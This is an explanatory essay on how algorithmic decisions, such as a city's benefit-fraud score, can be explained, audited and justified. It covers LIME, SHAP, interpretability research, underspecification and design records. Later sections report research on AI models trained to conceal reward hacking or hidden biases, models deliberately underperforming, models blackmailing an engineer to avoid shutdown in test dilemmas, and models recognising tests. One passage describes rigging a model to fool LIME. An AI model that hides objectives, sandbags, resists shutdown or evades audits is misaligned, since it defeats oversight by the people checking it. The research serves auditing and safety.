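Suppose people complain, and a spokesperson says the city wanted to catch honest mistakes early, before applicants ran up debts. That may be a good argument for the design, but it is false as an explanation, because nobody had thought of it when the city made the choice.

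When the council is deciding whether to keep the model, it should consider every argument on its merits, no matter when someone thought of it. But to judge the people who built the model, the council needs to know what they actually considered. Their true reason is also a better guide to what they will do next, because a team that once chose what to predict based on the old files will probably do so again.

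An invented reason often fits badly with the rest of the design. A city that wanted to protect people from debt would probably have written to ask them to correct the form, and would have had little reason to hold back their payments. An auditor can look for mismatches like this even when nobody admits that the reason was added later.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, draws a similar distinction for credit scoring, using terms from the philosophy of science. How a system reached its result belongs to the "context of discovery", and the reasons that support the result belong to the "context of justification". A customer might learn that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal of a loan, but that figure doesn't show that the bank was entitled to count their age against them. Górski argues that people should receive a legal justification as well as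 the technical explanation.

### What an applicant, an auditor and a court need

*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines transparency as always being of something, to an audience, for a purpose. The information has to exist, and the audience must be able to get it, understand it and use it for that purpose. If the city put its program code online, the model might be transparent to an engineer looking for bugs but opaque to an applicant. The paper calls transparency moral when its purpose is to judge whether something supports or conflicts with the relevant values.

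The applicant usually wants a decision changed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. It also reports the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's view that the right to an explanation is based on people's ability to stand up for themselves in an informed way. The applicant therefore needs to know in plain words which entries raised her score, why the city uses them, and whom she can ask to review the decision.

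The current EU right to an explanation covers part of this. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people can expect an account of how their data led to the result, in enough detail to check and contest it. That might not help the applicant object to what the score measures. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) therefore proposes adding information about development decisions, such as the choice of training data. Few applicants will have time to study this, but a claimants' union could do it for them.

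To check whether the whole system does what the city says it does, an auditor needs test results for each group, the different versions of the model, and the alternatives the city rejected. The auditor may also need personal data and trade secrets that the city can't publish. Hayes and colleagues accept that a trustworthy auditor with enough power to enforce its findings can examine these in confidence. But the public then has to rely on the auditor's word, so the researchers also want auditors to publish their methods and rules.

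A court usually has a narrower question, such as whether the city had a lawful reason to treat one group worse than another. It needs evidence of who decided what, when and why, and a chance to question those people, but it may not need a full technical description of the model. Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, expects that if judges ask government agencies to explain their algorithms, agency heads will insist on explainable systems before anyone sues. Judges who use predictions of reoffending in sentencing also have a motive to demand explanations of those predictions, because they have to give reasons for their sentences.

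### Can a mistaken decision be justified?

Loi and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that if a system serves worthwhile goals, performs well enough and treats everyone consistently, all its decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. On this view, if the city's design were justified, the decision to investigate each of the 700 flagged applicants who have made no error would be justified too.

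One of them might answer that she accepts the system in general but would like the city to make an exception for her. Loi and colleagues reply with the example of a hospital that distributes a scarce, life-saving treatment by lottery. When the head physician's son needs it, the person in charge skips the draw and gives it to him. This is unfair to the other patients. And if everyone who wanted an exception got one, the lottery would no longer serve its purpose.

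Loi and colleagues support this with John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls held that if a society's institutions are just and people run them impartially, then whatever share each person ends up with is just, so nobody has to compare the shares with an ideal distribution. Loi and colleagues treat an algorithm as a small institution of this kind, with its design goals in place of Rawls's principles. They add that perfect prediction is often impossible because some outcomes depend on what people freely choose to do later. For example, nobody can know for certain whether a prisoner released on parole will commit another crime.

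The argument works well for the lottery, because no patient has a better claim to the treatment before the draw. But in the city's case, an application either contains an error or doesn't, whatever the model predicts, and the investigators can find out which. That makes the benefit score much more like a criminal trial than a fair bet, a distinction Rawls himself made in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Any result of a fair bet is fair, but a trial is supposed to reach the correct verdict. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, and Rawls counted that as an injustice even if nobody was at fault.

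So the city may have acted reasonably when it selected the applicant, and she may still not have received what she was due. If it held back her payment, it owes her the money and probably some compensation for the trouble. Whether the city holds back payments also affects whether the design was justified, because seven hundred unnecessary investigations are much easier to defend if the city keeps paying people while it checks their files.

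Unlike the physician's son, who offered no relevant reason for special treatment, the applicant has payslips that explain her income, so she may not be asking for a favour. The city could treat applicants consistently by letting everyone it flags show such evidence before it stops a payment. Similarly, an official who takes a seasonal worker's file off the pile is not acting arbitrarily if they would do the same for anyone with the same evidence.

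Behrends, Basl and Grant argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that people who make decisions about others owe them duties of consideration, which concern both what the decision-makers know and what they do. Using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, and Behrends and colleagues think this is a strong reason not to use opaque ones. If nobody at the benefits office has considered the applicant's evidence, the model's good average performance doesn't resolve her complaint. It's harder to say how much consideration the city owes to each of 10,000 applicants, since every hour spent on one file delays the others.

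Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is more sceptical about explanation. Taylor argues that the kind of explanation we have moral reasons to want is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. Design publicity avoids some of this difficulty because the reasons come from the designers, not the model. It also includes outcomes, as measured performance, but these can't replace the rest of the explanation because someone has to decide which outcomes to measure and how bad each kind of mistake is.

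People's sense of fairness can't settle what counts as an explanation of a design. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) describes earlier findings that a thorough explanation helps people judge whether a procedure is fair, and that people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to think its result is fair. This is a good reason to give explanations, but it also means a persuasive account of a bad design could lead people to accept results they ought to challenge.

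In any case, the city can't yet use the argument from procedural justice. Its model exceeds the city's own limit on wrongly flagging seasonal workers, so the design isn't justified even by the standard the city chose. The 150 innocent seasonal workers flagged for investigation can object to the design itself, without having to ask for an exception.

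## What can examining the trained model tell us about its design?

Suppose the seasonal workers take the city to court, but the engineers who built the benefit score have left and kept no design records. The workers' expert can still run the trained model on any application, real or invented, and may be able to inspect the numbers inside it. Some of the city's design choices will show up in the results, but others leave no trace in the model.

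### Three ways to explain one score

Most post-hoc methods explain one output at a time. They do this by changing the inputs and measuring how the output changes, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain an applicant's score, the software makes thousands of altered copies of her application and runs the model on each. It then fits a short formula to the results, in which copies that closely resemble the original count for more. The weights in that formula are the explanation. In symbols, the software looks for the formula g that minimises

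L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the model, z ranges over the altered copies, and π(z) measures how close each copy is to the original. L is large when the formula fits the model badly near this applicant. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the formula short.

LIME can expose a bad design. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The model was right about 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The builders had left the message headers in the data. Testing couldn't reveal this mistake because the test messages came from the same collection.

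Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. SHAP, the best-known software based on them, divides a model's output among the inputs in the same way. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set S keep the applicant's values and all the others take values from other people. With n inputs in total, the contribution of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

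The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The formula considers every order in which the inputs could be added and averages the difference that adding input i makes.

Suppose the city's model had only two inputs, whether the applicant's income is irregular and whether she has moved house recently. Both are true of her, and the model gives these results:

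| Inputs that keep her values | Average predicted chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Irregular income only | 20% |
| Recent move only | 10% |
| Both | 45% |

Each set has a weight of one half. Irregular income contributes ½ × (20 − 5) + ½ × (45 − 10) = 25 percentage points, and the recent move contributes ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (45 − 20) = 15. Together they account for the 40-point difference between the average applicant's 5% and her 45%. Each additional input doubles the number of sets, so the software usually estimates the values.

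To find a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for the application most similar to the applicant's that would have had a different result. Somebody has to decide how to measure similarity, including whether two fewer changes of income are a bigger difference than one fewer change of address.

### Why the explanations disagree

Suppose the model's score rises steeply up to four changes of income a year and then levels off. For an applicant with six changes, LIME may give the number of changes almost no weight, because one more or one fewer would not affect her score. SHAP may rank it first, because it compares her with other applicants, most of whom had no changes. A counterfactual explanation might be that she would have avoided investigation with only two changes. All three are true of the same model, but each would probably give her a different idea of why the city picked her.

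Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used explanation methods in their work. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

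Explanations also depend on details of the model that make little difference to its decisions. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compared two types of model trained on the same diabetes data. The models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for each. On credit data with 20 facts about each person, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another.

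Worse, a method can produce a convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random ones, and found the SHAP explanations hard to tell apart. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report the same problem across many newer methods, including some that examine a model's internal workings. These can give plausible explanations even of untrained networks. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show activity related to human emotions because of faulty statistics then common in the field. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives. The workers' expert could do a simple version of this by running the same method on a model trained on shuffled labels. If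 the two explanations look much the same, the original is not evidence about the city's model.

### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

Disagreement between explanations makes it harder for an engineer to find bugs, but the engineer wants the right answer. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. In an adversarial context, such as the lawsuit, the city produces the explanation and the workers want to use it against the city. The city can choose whichever combination of method, settings, model type and people to compare an applicant with makes it look best.

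The two-input model shows how much the last of these choices can matter. Suppose the city compares the applicant only with other seasonal workers, who all have irregular incomes and move house as often as anyone else. The average for this group is already 20%. Replacing her income with another seasonal worker's changes nothing, because theirs is irregular too, so irregular income now contributes 0 points and the recent move contributes 25. The city could truthfully tell the court that, according to a standard method, irregular income had no effect on her score.

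A dishonest developer can go further and design the model to mislead LIME. Many of the altered copies that LIME makes don't resemble any real person. For example, one might combine a student grant with a state pension. The developer could have the model use nationality to score real applicants and something harmless to score these unrealistic copies. LIME might then give nationality little weight. Bordt and colleagues cite working attacks of this kind.

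Agreement between explanation methods offers little reassurance either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between methods as something developers can adjust when they train a model. Reducing it may make the model easier to work with, but a court could no longer assume that two methods agree because both are right.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the city's explanations. Checking them requires being able to run the model, and anyone who can run the model can test it directly for discrimination. The workers' expert could submit pairs of applications that differ only in how regular the income is, or compare the rates of wrongful flags in a sample the expert chooses.

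This is good advice for deciding whether the model treats seasonal workers worse, but it understates how useful explanations are for suggesting what to test. An examiner of the newsgroup model would probably not have tried deleting the word "Posting" without first seeing it in an explanation. An examiner can use LIME to identify a possible problem, then confirm it with a direct test.

*Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) takes a more favourable view of post-hoc explanations. People explain their actions without describing what their neurons did, and Esposito thinks machines should likewise give reasons that users can understand and question, even if those reasons differ from the process that produced the result. Such reasons could help an applicant who wants to know which documents to bring to a review, but they work less well in court, where the city's explanation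 needs to be accurate as well as understandable. Bordt and colleagues point out that people who explain themselves repeatedly have a reason to be truthful, because they lose trust if they are caught being untruthful. That incentive does not protect an applicant who receives only one letter from the city.

### Models that people can read

The city could avoid many of these problems by using a model simple enough to read, such as a points formula or a small decision tree. People could then see from the rules how the model produced a score, so nobody would have to choose a method for approximating them. Cynthia Rudin argued for such models in 2019. Critics usually object that they are less accurate, and Esposito quotes the writer David Weinberger's worry about making AI "artificially stupid" so that people can follow it.

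How much worse a simpler model performs depends on the task. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models often outperform simpler ones, but the difference can be small when the data are a table of facts about people. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, linear regression performed about as well as a random forest on the diabetes and breast cancer data. Linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, while a random forest combines many decision trees. Two datasets can't show whether the same is true for benefit applications, but the city can find out by training both kinds of model and comparing their mistakes.

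A simple form doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a formula with hundreds of inputs is no easier to follow than a black box. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly readable models made people worse at spotting and correcting a model's mistakes.

Even a model that everyone understands doesn't show its designers' reasons. Amsterdam's model was readable in this sense, but it was still hard to explain why the bias reversed during its pilot. If the city's formula gives three points for irregular income, the workers' expert can see that rule but not whether the points reflect real mistakes by seasonal workers or closer scrutiny by investigators. The formula also doesn't show whether the engineers considered leaving income out.

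### Reading the inside of a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have too many parts for anyone to read them like a points formula. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts do and how they combine. The simplest part is the neuron, which takes numbers from earlier in the model and produces one number, its activation. The neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the information passing through the model, and the activation determines the strength and direction of that addition.

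For years, most researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to study, because a single neuron often responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The AI company Anthropic (2023) wrote that the individual neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading theory, called superposition, was that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts share neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into cleaner units called features.

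Two publications challenged that view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers could account for a model's behaviour with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. In preliminary checks of an open language model, counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% had one main function and another 7% had two related functions. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one function.

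The next month, Goodfire published more detailed tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Using these, another model could distinguish with 95% accuracy between passages that activate a neuron and random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

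Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported related findings from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" in text about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure does not directly confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it describes single moments rather than everything a neuron does.

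Understanding a model's individual neurons isn't enough to understand the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In one family of models, the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Someone who understood every one of those neurons would still have to work out how they combine. The connections can also be misleading, because two parts that never work together can have a strong connection that looks important but does nothing useful, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

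Perhaps for this reason, some leading teams have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to more practical problems (Nanda, Engels et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team made a similar change (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning and on finding out why particular incidents happened.

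### Tracing behaviour back to the training data

A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so a different approach is to look for the examples responsible. This is training-data attribution. In principle the method is simple: remove an example, train the model again, and see what changes. The influence of example i on the output for x is

influence(i, x) = f(x) after training on all the data − f(x) after training on everything except i

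The city could do this with its small model. Removing one old file would probably change very little, but removing every file from one investigator might noticeably lower the scores of seasonal workers. That would be good evidence that this investigator's findings had influenced the model, but it wouldn't show whether the investigator was biased or had handled more faulty files.

Retraining a large language model without each of its training examples in turn would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect of removing an example mathematically. Even a perfect estimate for single examples could mislead, because if a thousand documents repeat the same false claim, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though together they caused the model to state it.

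It is easier to find out what a developer did late in training, because an examiner can compare the model with an earlier version. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) describes how comparing neurons in this way helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also examined models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. So if designers have stated what a design step was meant to achieve, an examiner can sometimes check whether it did.

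### Can outsiders find a flaw from training?

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this with an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high marks from the automatic scoring used in training without doing what the designers wanted. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with auditing tools, and three found it. But in another study that year, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only question the models couldn't identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

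Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe both studies in *AuditBench*. They wanted a test they could repeat many times, since people can play such a game only once before they know the answer. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

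With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings for ordinary text, and the suspect model then continued them outside the chat format, where it revealed more. Tools based on the model's internals did less well overall but helped in some cases. In one group of models, for example, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts without such tools, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. One internal adjustment, meant to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

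The agent's success depended heavily on how the developers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Developers' training choices therefore partly determine how well outsiders can examine their models.

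These experiments show that outsiders can sometimes find a training flaw that a model's makers have tried to hide. But in each case somebody had planted the flaw and could confirm a correct guess. An auditor of a commercial model has nobody to confirm a guess in this way, and doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than flaws that develop gradually during ordinary training.

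### Which design choices can an examiner recover?

For the workers' expert, the answer differs from one design choice to the next:

| Design choice | What the expert can find out from the model | What the expert needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The problem to solve | Almost nothing. | Why the city looked for errors and not for people who had never claimed. |
| The quantity to predict | Whether known honest mistakes score as high as known fraud. | Whether anyone proposed predicting fraud alone. |
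| The labels | Whether seasonal workers get higher scores than their true error rate justifies, if the expert has a fair sample of checked files. | How investigators chose whom to check in the past. |
| The inputs | Which facts affect the score, and by how much. | Which other inputs the engineers tried, and why they dropped them. |
| The threshold | How many people each possible threshold would flag wrongly. | Who chose the threshold, and how they weighed those people's interests. |

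Better tools will probably improve the middle column, but they can't fill in the last one. Two cities could train the same program on the same files. One predicts all errors because the old forms had a single box for them. The other spends a month debating whether to predict fraud instead, hears from claimants, and decides against it. If the training runs are otherwise the same, the two models will be identical. The expert couldn't tell from examining either model which city it came from, although a court might judge the two cities very differently.

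Examining the model can still show that an account of its design is false. If a city official testifies that the engineers removed all information about irregular income from the inputs, the expert can change the monthly figures on a test application without changing the yearly total, and show the court that the score goes up.

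## Why is it hard to explain a design before it is deployed?

The best time to ask engineers for their reasons is before deployment, while they remember the arguments and can still change the system. The city's engineers could then tell the council why they chose to predict errors rather than fraud. The council would also want to know how the score would affect applicants, but the engineers could only partly answer. Some effects appear only when many people depend on a system, and some of a model's behaviour doesn't follow from anything its builders decided.

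### Effects that appear only with use

While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, it has become entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. Philosophers call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology*.

Before launch, the city's engineers can run the model on old applications and count how many innocent people it would have flagged. But those applications can't show whether seasonal workers will stop claiming once they hear about the investigations, or whether officials will stop reading files after months of agreeing with the score. The city could know both in five years, but by then it may have signed a long contract with the supplier and reassigned the staff who used to choose cases.

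Kuilman uses three phases from research on organisations to describe how options narrow. At first an organisation can explore freely. Its early choices then make some options harder to pursue, though it still has some choice. After a critical point it is locked in, and each decision follows almost automatically from earlier ones. If someone asks the city at that stage why it uses the model, the true answer may be that everything else now depends on it.

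Entrenchment also makes the alternatives harder to imagine. In one of Kuilman's examples, the invention of antibiotics ended interest in treating disease with bacteriophages, which are viruses that attack bacteria. Hospitals now have bacteria that resist antibiotics, but nobody knows whether the abandoned research would have produced anything better. It is hard to explain why people built a system one way rather than another if nobody developed the alternative.

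AI can become entrenched unusually fast because people can use it without first building roads or power lines. Kuilman points to how quickly ChatGPT changed office work. AI systems also tend to favour whatever is already in their data, so a description of past decisions can turn into a rule for future ones. Once the city uses its model to choose which files investigators open, next year's findings will come mostly from people the model had already flagged. If the city retrains the model on those findings, it will have little evidence that the model was wrong about anyone else, unless it also keeps checking a random sample of files.

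One response to the dilemma is to write scenarios of how a technology might change society, which involves a lot of guesswork. Another is to treat the technology as an experiment on society and introduce it in small steps, as Ibo van de Poel has proposed. But small experiments can miss effects that depend on scale. Car emissions, for instance, became a problem largely because so many people drive.

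Kuilman's own proposals would mostly make it easier to change course later. One is interoperability, which means building parts that people can swap. E-mail providers share open standards, so people can switch providers and still write to everyone they know, whereas someone who leaves a messaging app may lose their contacts. The city could insist that its forms and files work with any model, or with none. Interoperability wouldn't help if scoring applicants was itself a mistake. Limiting the number of users would at least contain the damage, but Kuilman admits that it could also hide harms that only appear at scale.

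Another proposal is to hold designers responsible for complications for a fixed period, somewhat like a copyright term. That would give the city's supplier a reason to look for problems before launch. It could also discourage suppliers from using the dilemma to excuse foreseeable harm, of which there is plenty. For example, the company behind the health software that underestimated Black patients' needs found the bias in its own data after outside researchers had shown it what to measure.

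An explanation before deployment should therefore distinguish what the builders have measured from what they predict. The city might predict that no more than 5% of eligible seasonal workers will stop claiming, and say when it will check. If 12% stop, nobody can later claim that the city expected it.

### The same recipe can produce different models

Engineers choose how to train a model, but they don't choose the numbers that training produces. Often, many different sets of numbers fit the past cases equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back test cases. Those models may behave very differently in use.

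They begin with a standard model of an epidemic. Out of a population of N people, S can still catch the disease and I are infected. The number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S is close to N and the equation becomes

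dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Forecasters can therefore work out the difference between β and 1/D from early case numbers, but not the value of either. Suppose one forecaster estimates that β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, and another estimates that β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. Both get a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early cases equally well. But in the first forecast about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by computer, the forecast depended on the arbitrary starting value of D. Real forecasters narrow the range with outside evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

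The same thing happens in much larger models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

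The researchers also trained ten models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. The models differed more in performance on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Another ten models, which identified skin conditions, differed more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. For most skin types this could have been chance, and D'Amour and colleagues call the evidence for the remaining one exploratory.

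Their clearest example for fairness comes from 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, which rated how similar two sentences were and agreed with human ratings about equally well. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others. An engineer who checked only the ordinary test scores could have released either kind.

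Underspecification is a different problem from the model that detected snow instead of wolves. Snow was correlated with wolves in those training photographs, so any model trained on them might have picked it up. With underspecification, one model may use a harmful shortcut while another from the same process does not. Engineers may therefore be able to choose a better model without losing accuracy, but they have to test for the difference.

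Suppose the city's engineers train ten models that differ only in their random seed, and each finds about 300 errors among the 1,000 applications it flags. The share of innocent seasonal workers flagged might range from 9% to 15%. If the engineers keep the first model they trained, and its share is 15%, they can't explain that figure by describing the data and the objective, because all ten models shared them. The council needs test results for the exact model the city will use.

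D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific things that a model should or shouldn't do. The engineers could compare groups of applicants, as the city did with seasonal workers. They could also try the model on applications from a neighbouring town, or change a fact that shouldn't affect an applicant's score and see whether the score changes. Someone has to specify what the model should do before each test, so stress tests can still miss problems like the one Amsterdam had with parents, a group its bias analysis hadn't examined.

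### Good behaviour that doesn't carry over

Language model developers face a larger version of this problem, because people use these models for tasks that nobody tested them on. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, including in unfamiliar situations. But in 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

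In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had done this. They concluded that the safety training had a gap because it consisted mostly of ordinary chat conversations, while in the tests the models acted as agents that could use software tools. Someone could have read all of that training data before release and found only good behaviour, without learning what the models would do as agents.

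Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train a model on situations like the tests. They used about 10,000 examples in which an AI assistant declined to do the harmful thing, but this only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

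A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the assistant for advice, worked just as well with about 3 million tokens as the test-like examples did with 85 million. The smaller set also produced a better-behaved model on a broader assessment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like situations, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models.

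A good test result can therefore mean different things depending on how the developers got it. If they trained a model on situations like those in the test, passing is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations. Anyone judging an explanation of the design needs to know how closely the training examples resembled the test.

They also need to know about earlier stages of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical alignment training. The difference came from documents about the intended values that the developers had used at an earlier stage.

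There is some evidence that developers can make improvements carry over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used to develop them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public tests already existed for all ten problems, and developers can't use this approach for a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

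Researchers cannot yet fully predict the results of training, and Lindsey gives the goal of doing so as one reason why Anthropic needs interpretability research. Tests before release are also weaker evidence if a model can recognise them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised tests without saying so.

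### What design records can add

Written records can preserve what the builders knew at the time, what they had tested and why they made their choices, but the council can't learn from them how a model will behave in untested situations.

A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it and why, whom it covers, how people labelled it and what it is unsuitable for. The city's datasheet should state that investigators checked only the past applications they chose. An engineer in another department who wanted to reuse the data would then know not to assume that the unchecked applications were free of errors.

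A model card does the same for a trained model. It lists the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, test results for different groups and known weaknesses. Because of underspecification, it should also identify the exact version the engineers tested. *Transparency and Accountability* describes a study in which radiologists wanted to know how a cancer prognosis system compared with human experts, what was difficult for it, what data its builders had trained it on and whether it had information they lacked. A good model card could answer most of these questions before the hospital used the system on any patient.

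Neither document has to say why the builders made their choices. Engineers record this separately, as design rationale. An entry states the question, the options, the arguments for each, the decision and who made it. One of the city's entries might read:

- **Question:** Should the model predict any error or only fraud?
- **For fraud only:** Honest mistakes may not justify an investigation.
- **For any error:** The old files have a single box for errors. Separating out fraud would mean rereading 6,000 files, which would take about four months.
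- **Decision:** Any error. The head of the benefits office decided this on 3 March, against the advice of one engineer.
- **Reconsider if:** More than half of the errors found in the first three months are honest mistakes.

This takes perhaps ten minutes to write, and it gives the head of the office a chance to notice that the whole design depends on a box on an old form.

Documents like these describe a system but don't show that it is good enough to use. Safety engineers make that argument in an assurance case, which connects a claim to evidence. Suppose the city has retrained its model to meet its limit of 2 percentage points for seasonal workers. A small part of the assurance case might look like this:

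| Part | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Innocent seasonal workers will be at most 2 percentage points more likely than other innocent applicants to be flagged. |
| Argument | The model stayed within this limit in testing. The test applications resemble those the city will receive, their labels are correct, and the city will use the same model that the engineers tested. |
| Evidence | The model flagged 80 of 1,000 innocent seasonal workers (8%) and 595 of 8,500 other innocent applicants (7%). |

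The measured gap is 1 point, so the model passes the city's test. But the claim is about future applicants, and the test included only 1,000 innocent seasonal workers. With the usual allowance for chance, the true gap could be as large as 2.8 points. To rule out a gap above 2 points, the city would need to test the model on about 4,000 innocent seasonal workers, if the measured gap stayed at 1 point.

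A critic can also challenge each part of the argument. If the city introduces a new form along with the model, the old applications may not resemble the new ones. If the engineers retrain the model the night before launch, the evidence is about a different model. The assurance case doesn't settle these matters, but it helps the council see which questions to ask.

These records are most useful if people can follow the links between them, a property engineers call traceability. An auditor should be able to start from the 2-point limit and find the test, the model version, the data behind it and the person who approved it. The links should also work in the other direction, so that if someone discovers that one investigator's findings were unreliable, the city can find every model it trained on them.

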